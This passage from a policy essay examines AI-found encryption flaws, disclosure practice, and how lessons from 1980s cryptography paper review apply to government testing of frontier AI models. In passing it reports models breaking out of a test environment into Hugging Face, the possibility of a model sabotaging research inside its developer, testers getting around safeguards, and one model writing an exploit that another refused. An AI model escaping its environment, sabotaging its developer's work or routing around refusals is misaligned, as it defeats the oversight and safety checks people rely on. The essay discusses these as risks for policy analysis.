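Anyone with enough training could examine the lattice papers, and Anthropic had published proofs that a computer could check, but human experts were still needed. As the cryptographer Matthew Green had explained in July in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but experts often have to check that the theorem is stated properly. For example, a correct proof about a simplified lattice might not apply to the lattices in NIST's standards. The panel also had to work out what resources the attack would require in practice, and it used AI models to help.

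Only a small circle of people could do any of this for the secret findings. The best public confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on December 3 that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's statement is good evidence that the problem is real, but he would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

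A company can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. Green pointed out that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone with the code could check whether it recovered keys and signed messages. A company that wanted to hide its method could keep the code private and forge signatures on messages that outsiders chose. This would not work for an attack that makes codebreaking somewhat easier but still impractical. The companies' statement included no demonstration of either kind.

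In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for these networks, without saying that anyone had broken them. A method could therefore be on the list because of an old policy or a new discovery, and experts had to study the wording for clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, found the implications "somewhat hard to interpret" and tried to work out the affected algorithms by "reading between the lines".

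### How could users protect themselves?

For the lattice attack, the panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It told them to choose the highest security level that each application could support and to make their systems easy to change. The panel also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes built on different mathematics. An attacker has to break both, so one unexpected discovery is less likely to expose the message.

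The simpler advice about the secret weaknesses was to move to post-quantum cryptography quickly, starting with the most important systems. This was useful because people could follow it without knowing what the weaknesses were. The NSA also suggested larger versions of some established algorithms as a stopgap. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the main advice, moving the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

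Withholding the name of a flawed algorithm makes it harder to decide what to fix first. A hospital might have 100 systems, 60 using one old algorithm and 40 using another. If only the second had a serious weakness, the hospital would want to replace those 40 first. Without the name, it might spend months replacing the other 60 while the vulnerable ones stayed in use. The companies' best argument for withholding the name is that it would also tell attackers where to look, though the companies had already revealed that there was a flaw to find.

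Moving later also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read once they had the means. If a spy records a company's messages in December 2026, an upgrade in June 2027 will not protect those copies.

### How did markets and governments react?

The December 2 warning caused much more alarm than the lattice papers alone would have justified. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin had reached a two-year low by the next day. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that investors also bought shares in cybersecurity companies. The sources can't show how much of this came from the secret findings, because the warning came two days after the lattice papers and rumours about AI and encryption had already been spreading for days.

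The two disclosures were also easy to confuse. Matishak and Martin reported on December 2 that it was unclear whether the agencies' warning concerned Anthropic's papers. Whitehouse had to explain the next day that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark".

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the alarm. He wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", but he could not give all the details. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince soon softened his warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

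On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to those standards faster. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and cybersecurity expert, pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's confidence seemed to concern only the lattice papers. He feared that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline.

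Britain kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. In the United States, an order President Trump signed in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Soghoian said NIST was now promising a faster schedule for retiring the old standards.

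By December 5, officials were trying to calm the public. "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food," one official told Caputo and colleagues. The White House circulated the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers commonly handle flaws through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, tells the browser's maker privately, and they agree to publish the details after the maker has had time to write and distribute a fix, perhaps 60 days. Most attackers then learn about the flaw only when users can already protect themselves. The agreed date also pressures a maker that might prefer to do nothing, and publication lets other experts check the fix and look for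 similar flaws.

Anthropic handled the lattice papers in a similar way. It gave experts two weeks to study the results and then published them on the same day as the experts' assessment. The attack was so impractical that nobody needed an emergency fix. The panel said it welcomed such research from AI companies when they disclosed it responsibly.

A weakness in widely used mathematics is much harder to handle because no single maker can fix it. Many thousands of organisations may have to replace the affected algorithm, and telling all of them would amount to telling the public. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for keeping the flaws secret for longer. At least one company that could protect large numbers of users, Cloudflare, received some information early, through a private briefing.

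Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for releasing the details. They may do so once the most important systems have moved to new algorithms. Until then, independent researchers can't check whether the official advice is adequate, or whether the same weakness affects a system that nobody has thought to replace.

### Telling an agency that could use the flaw

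A browser maker has good reason to want flaws in its browser fixed, but the NSA has mixed incentives when it comes to flaws in cryptography, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. For example, a foreign ministry might plan to keep using a weak algorithm until 2030. If the NSA can exploit the weakness and published details persuade the ministry to upgrade in 2027, the agency could lose three years of readable messages. American companies using the same algorithm would benefit from upgrading earlier.

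The NSA's warning is evidence that defence mattered in its decision, since foreign governments could read the warning too. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, as saying that such a warning was "quite rare." But the agency could have delayed it or kept it vague to protect an intelligence source. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it did, or whether it has used the weaknesses itself.

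It is also unclear whether the NSA learned about the flaws from the companies. Soghoian wrote that only people with access to classified information could know whether the agency had found them earlier. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", which is some evidence that the NSA had not. But his agency's information came from the United States, and he left it to the NSA to answer questions about who made the discovery. Government cryptologists have kept such a discovery secret before, when they found the technique behind RSA years before its public inventors did.

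The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or help people fix it. Soghoian argues that the process is "tilted". He says the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST instead of the NSA representing the government, so that the public has a source of advice without a codebreaking mission.

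### The pause in research

Besides wanting early notice, the NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to the Reuters report. Google's work nearly stopped in November. Anthropic still published its lattice papers that month, so the pause evidently did not cover all its finished work.

The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a "first look" at significant codebreaking results. It had no such advantage in the 1980s, when researchers could submit papers to the agency and to journals at the same time. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or how the government would enforce them.

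OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's role, calling codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying the government should decide "who sees what when." Anthropic and OpenAI sounded less comfortable in their joint statement. They defended their research, saying it gave defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they restricted access to their findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

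Many outside experts opposed controls on research. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that independent specialists and large companies thought such controls would harm national security. In July, before the public knew about the secret findings, Green had argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Finding a weak candidate early is much cheaper than replacing it after billions of devices depend on it.

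Soghoian expected foreign companies to do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead, though the lead in codebreaking may differ from the lead in AI generally.

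The proposed rules could also exclude some of the people best able to help. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and the other source said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work if the government classified it.

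## Which lessons carry over to AI models?

Most of the rules that would have improved the review of cryptography papers would also improve the review of AI models. The argument for keeping the review voluntary is weaker for models, because a model can do more damage than a paper and can do some of it before its developer releases it.

### Was cryptography a special case?

In 1982 Wallerstein left open whether other fields could copy the Study Group's plan, but he listed three unusual features of cryptography that they would have to consider. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA understood the subject and used it in its own work. And few papers caused trouble.

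Frontier AI also has few developers, about five according to Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American developer takes part in voluntary testing. Officials can therefore reach most of the American industry by contacting a handful of companies.

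But AI companies are rivals, unlike the cryptographers, who were colleagues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that holds back a model for a month may lose customers to a competitor that didn't wait, whereas a professor who held back a paper for that long usually gave up little.

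The NSA's expertise carries over to hacking but not to every danger from AI models. Its staff break into foreign computers, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work on a real network. Other agencies know more about biological weapons, but Khan points out that the government has no workable way to use their secret information in model tests. No accepted method exists for measuring the risk that people will lose control of a model. The government also depends on developers for much of the skill needed for testing, whereas the NSA had plenty of its own cryptographers.

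The comparison is weakest on the share of cases that raise concerns. The NSA objected to only about 4 to 7 percent of papers and could let the rest through. Under the June order, the government asks for access only to models above a threshold of hacking ability, so every model that gets a full review is a potential problem. Testers who examine a model's safeguards closely also tend to find some way around them, as they did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025. Reviewers therefore can't expect to approve most models without hesitation. They have to decide each time how much danger is acceptable in a useful product, which takes more than technical skill.

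### How do models differ from papers?

| | Cryptography paper in the 1980s | Frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | A fixed text that a specialist can read in full | A working system that testers can only try out on samples |
| Harm from release | Foreign governments may switch to better ciphers | Users may attack computers or get help with weapons |
| Undoing a release | Impossible once copies circulate | Possible for closed models, though not for harm already done |
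| Cost of delay | Usually small, since journals took months anyway | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead |
| Substitutes abroad | Foreign researchers may publish the same result | Chinese models are about three months behind, by some estimates |
| Open-weight models | No separate category, since anyone could keep and use a published paper | Anyone can keep and alter a copy, and the August framework reportedly exempts them |
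| Use before release | Colleagues read drafts | Employees may use the model for months |

A paper stays the same after review, but a developer may change a model every few weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a model can't break into a company network might lapse when the developer gives the model a new hacking tool.

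Even a fresh test of one model can miss dangers that arise when several models work together. De Mooy points out that AI agents share memory and use each other's output and outside tools, while current reviews cover each model separately. For example, one model might find a flaw in a program but refuse to write an attack, and another might write the attack because its prompt leaves out what the code is for.

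A reviewer's mistake does less harm when the model is closed, because the model can be withdrawn. The Commerce Department sent its export letter three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Within hours nobody could use the model. But a criminal who had stolen data with it during those three days would still have the data. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, adds in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a withdrawn model's weights remain on the developer's computers, where a thief could still copy them.

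The government's check of a closed model before release can be fairly short if it keeps testing the model afterwards. An open-weight model is more like a paper in that it can't be recalled once it is released, so later tests can't make up for a weak check beforehand.

### Say exactly what the review covers

Researchers in the 1980s could not be sure which subjects the NSA wanted to review, although earlier voluntary schemes had worked best when they were specific.

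De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will ask to review it. The encryption export rules are a precedent, because the government published key lengths in them but kept its methods of assessment secret. The equivalent for AI would be to publish a list of the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

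Some laws and bills use a simpler threshold, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations, and a draft American bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sets it ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers can work it out before training starts, but De Mooy thinks it should serve only as a first screen. A developer can stay just below the threshold, better algorithms can make a smaller model equally capable, and further training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computation.

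A fixed threshold can also cover too much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, complained that a bill written by Anthropic used the 10²⁵ threshold and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A startup that trains its models with 10²⁴ operations today and doubles the amount every year would cross that threshold in a little over three years, even if the leading models were far ahead by then.

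A narrow definition may leave out a danger that nobody has thought of yet, which is a reason to let officials add subjects openly as they learn more. That risk doesn't justify a vague definition, which would leave developers guessing about the dangers officials already know. Legislators may also struggle to write a precise definition. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Even so, the government could publish the broad categories in the June framework now and improve them later.

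### Set a deadline and decide what happens when it passes

The Study Group asked the NSA to return papers promptly but set no deadline. Authors could accept this because the journals' referees were reading the papers at the same time. The number of days matters a great deal to AI companies. The May draft of Trump's order allowed 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed version allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

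A 30-day review need not delay a launch by 30 days. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", and a 30-day delay would be about 70 percent as long. But if the government tests a nearly finished model while the developer's own staff are still testing it, most of the review adds no delay. Running the two reviews at once worked well for cryptographers, and it should be safer for closed models because the public can't yet use the model while the government examines it.

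Testers may run out of time, though. Khan analysed a proposal that OpenAI published in June 2026, under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI completed about two evaluations a month up to May 2026. At that rate, if three developers finished models in the same month, the third model could be released without a completed evaluation. A developer with something to hide could deliberately choose a busy month.

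Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or allowing a limited extension when it falls behind. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. These ideas could be combined by giving reviewers one extension of, say, two weeks, after which the government would have to use a legal power or allow the release.

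The government gives up little by accepting a deadline in a voluntary system, because developers can already release their models whenever they like. A deadline would still protect developers from informal pressure. De Mooy points out that during the limited release of GPT-5.6, nobody outside could tell when the 30 days had started, what would justify more time, or what would happen at the end.

### Give reasons in writing

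When the Patent Office sent George Davida a secrecy order in 1978, it did not justify the order, tell him how long it would last or explain whether he could appeal. There was no public document in Merkle's case. The 2026 letter to Anthropic had the same fault as Davida's order, since it gave no details of the danger.

An agency may have to reveal a secret to explain a request. This was a serious problem in cryptography, where an author might have learned from a full explanation which country's messages the NSA was reading. It is usually a smaller problem with AI, because the reviewers' most important finding is often a flaw in the developer's own product, which they have to describe so the developer can fix it. OpenAI fixed the problems in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after CAISI explained them. Some tests may draw on intelligence about foreign hackers, and for those De Mooy would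 let the government black out narrow parts of its explanation.

De Mooy would also limit reviewers to five possible decisions:

- release the model
- release it with conditions
- allow only limited use
- delay it for a fixed time to gather more evidence
- restrict it under a named law

Each decision would come with written reasons citing a published standard. Under this system, the government would have had to place its request about GPT-5.6 in one of these categories, and the public would have learned whether officials had found a danger or only wanted more time.

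The need for a written explanation is one of the best-supported lessons from cryptography. The lack of a record hurt both sides in Merkle's case, and writing an explanation takes very little work compared with a month of testing.

### Let someone outside the agency hear an appeal

There is less evidence that an appeal process helps, because no author appears to have taken a dispute to the Study Group's advisory committee. The committee may have encouraged the NSA to make reasonable requests, or authors may have forgotten that it existed.

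An appeal process could also be useful for requests that a company can refuse. The government can do much more harm to an AI company than it could to most cryptographers, so a company may comply with a request it considers mistaken. Challenging the request in court can take years. De Mooy proposes an appeal to another government authority, as companies already have in areas such as medicines and aviation.

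The difficulty is finding people who are independent, technically expert and cleared to see the evidence. The White House helps decide which models the June order covers, so a panel it chose would not be very independent. Any panel would also have to work quickly, because a company would do better to accept a two-week delay than to wait a month for its appeal to be heard.

An appeal is worth having if officials use the review to ask for delays or restrictions. If officials only report flaws and leave the decision to developers, an appeal matters much less than a deadline or written reasons.

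### Publish the number of reviews and requests

The few counts that survive from the 1980s are the best evidence of how voluntary review worked. But the NSA had stopped giving exact numbers by 1988, so outsiders could no longer follow the review closely at a time when its importance may have been changing.

De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures for AI reviews, including the number of models, the length of each review and the outcome. The figures should also show separately what the government requested and what developers did in response. Suppose the government reported that it had reviewed 12 models, asked for changes to five and got them in four. Congress would then know that one developer had released a model without making a change the government wanted, and it could ask why.

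With so few developers, publishing the number of models found to have serious flaws might reveal too much. If the government announced that one of three models it reviewed in August had a serious flaw, hackers would know to concentrate on those three. Publishing a yearly total a few months after the year ends would largely avoid this problem.

The promise to publish also has to be hard to break, as the June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports showed. De Mooy suggests that an agency should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within, if it fails to report. If the failures continued, the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it. This rule would be secure only if it were written into law, because a president can cancel a rule that rests only on an executive order.

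### Who should do the testing?

The NSA's two missions made cryptographers suspicious of its advice on the Data Encryption Standard. An AI developer has a similar reason to worry that the agency will use the flaws a model finds instead of having them fixed.

However, the agency is good at judging attacks partly because it carries them out. Wallerstein listed this experience among the conditions that made review possible in cryptography. A testing office without access to experienced hackers might miss dangers that they would notice.

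The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, assess the government's standards. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and experts in AI and computer security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation admits that this would add time and cost but considers both manageable.

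The proposal would probably help catch technical mistakes, such as a benchmark whose answers a model could find online. It would do less to separate testing from spying. The centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and they might be reluctant to contradict an important customer.

Ball and Frazier separate the roles more clearly. In their plan, CAISI would run the tests and pass any warnings to CISA. They also want CISA to protect what developers share as carefully as it protects private researchers' reports of software flaws. The NSA could still lend experts and supply test problems to CAISI, but it would not need to decide which models the government reviews, which is the part of its present role least related to its expertise.

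Their plan also fits the lessons about narrow scope and deadlines, since it covers models with materially new abilities and lasts only a few weeks. But it has no formal appeals process, and it depends on developers agreeing to take part.

### Who should get a model early?

The history of cryptography offers little guidance on choosing trusted partners, because the NSA never decided which mathematicians could read a paper first. In 2026, officials were approving which organisations could use a new model before everyone else. A bank with early access could find and fix flaws in its own systems while a competitor waited.

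The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might cover any company that supplies electricity to more than a million people. The government could still keep the approved companies' names secret so that attackers don't know whom to target. De Mooy worries that without such criteria, researchers and small firms will never have enough influence to get on the list. That concern is reasonable, because the big developers' well-known customers are the easiest partners to think of.

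### Do not rely on voluntary review to catch the worst case

Voluntary review gave the NSA little protection against the "blockbuster" paper it feared, because an author could choose not to submit it or the agency's readers could miss its importance.

The same weaknesses compound in AI review. Suppose developers submit 80 percent of dangerous models and testers recognise 90 percent of those. The review then catches 72 percent, and better tests can't help with the 20 percent that are never submitted. If four dangerous models appear over several years, the chance of catching them all is only about 27 percent.

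*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared ways to make developers protect their models from theft and misuse. It drew on interviews and seven sets of American security rules from industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study rated voluntary collaboration low for security and likely compliance, though it was the least burdensome approach for companies. Government-enforced standards were rated high for security and compliance but were the most burdensome.

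These ratings are judgements, and they cover security practices rather than tests of a model's abilities. The cryptography record is more encouraging about compliance, since all nine authors who received a request in 1984 changed or withdrew their papers. But we can learn little from nine cooperative authors about the one person or company most likely to refuse, so a voluntary review can be good at finding ordinary flaws and still offer weak protection against a rare disaster.

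### Does testing before release come too late?

METR argued in January 2025 that an AI model can be dangerous before a company releases it. Criminals or foreign spies might steal it, employees might secretly misuse it, or the model itself might pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research inside the company. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it wants developers to look for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before their own staff use the model widely.

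AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that leading models spend months inside a company before release, partly for testing and partly because they are useful for research and programming. If employees use a model for three months and the government gets access for the last 30 days, they will have used it for about two months before the review begins. A model can do harm while it is still inside a company, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

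Cryptographers shared drafts before the NSA saw them, but an unpublished theorem couldn't act on its own, as an AI model might. The government would have to start reviewing AI models earlier to deal with the same gap between sharing and review.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, would require developers to disclose any system that reaches the state of the art on the June order's classified test, whatever its stage of development. This would cover internal use, but it could be hard to apply because a model's abilities change throughout training. A developer might have to test a model every few days to know when it had reached that level. METR suggests testing before widespread internal use, which gives developers a clearer moment to act. The government could do a first review at that point and a shorter one before release.

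### What would a compulsory system look like?

OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory without letting CAISI block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, and could still face legal claims for severe harm. Khan thinks this makes the evaluation close to advisory. Publicity and lawsuits may be enough for ordinary flaws, since companies want to protect their reputations, but they are a poor defence against a catastrophe that a later lawsuit can't undo.

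The proposal would still be stronger than the June order, because a developer could no longer skip the test or withhold the result. The equivalent in cryptography would have been a rule requiring researchers to send their papers to the NSA and publish its objections alongside them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine the whole AI company, including its security and its use of unreleased models. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit that thorough.

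Private auditors could supplement the few government experts, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can put pressure on it. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between audit firms and developers, and new ways to pay for audits. They also want a nonprofit body, with standards approved by the government, to oversee the auditors. Khan questions whether the government needs such an elaborate system for about five developers. A draft House bill would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year, or about $20 million per developer. Government testers might be quicker to organise and would not depend on the developers' fees, though CAISI would have to compete with the developers for staff.

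*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place independent evaluators inside companies, limit the use of new models to build better ones, and slow development at the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passages on enforcement. The government could block a release, or training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a well-defined process so that officials could not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

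| Proposal | Who tests | Can the government block a release? | Does it cover use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier | CAISI | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposal, as analysed by Khan | CAISI, with private assessors later | No | Yes, through periodic assessments |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | No | Yes |
| Amodei | Government agencies or testers they license | Yes | Yes |

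Amodei's outline best fits the cryptography lesson about the worst case, because it covers every frontier company and applies before release. It also fits the lesson about written reasons in principle, though how well it would work depends on the details of the process. Lifland doubts that any process could prevent disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Lifland still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests.

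Amodei would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated with great uncertainty that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown and an agreement with China because he thinks researchers need years to make such systems safe.

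Courts could still hold AI companies liable if government review became compulsory. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new law. That would give developers a reason to keep looking for dangers after the government finished testing.

### Would the big companies write rules for themselves?

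Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that big developers can afford the fixed costs of the rules, while businesses that make many small custom models can't.

The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. But the startup pays only if the law covers it, so the argument depends largely on where the law sets the threshold. The government could also pay for the tests, as it does when CAISI evaluates a model. That would remove much of the cost for a small company that reached the frontier.

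Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule based only on company size would miss a dangerous model from a small developer. Basing the rule on a model's abilities would avoid that gap, but it might also cover more of the companies that Sacks wants to protect.

Khan describes a less visible kind of capture. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop its tests with the developers, using measurements they supply. Even a neutral law would favour those companies if they shaped the tests that determine what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final decision about what the tests contain. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026)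 likewise supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Voluntary review carries this danger too. Companies sent the government edits to a draft of the voluntary August framework, and competitors who weren't invited couldn't read either the draft or the result. The Study Group also included people its plan would affect, but it published the plan with Davida's dissent, so other researchers could read both before deciding whether to send in their papers.
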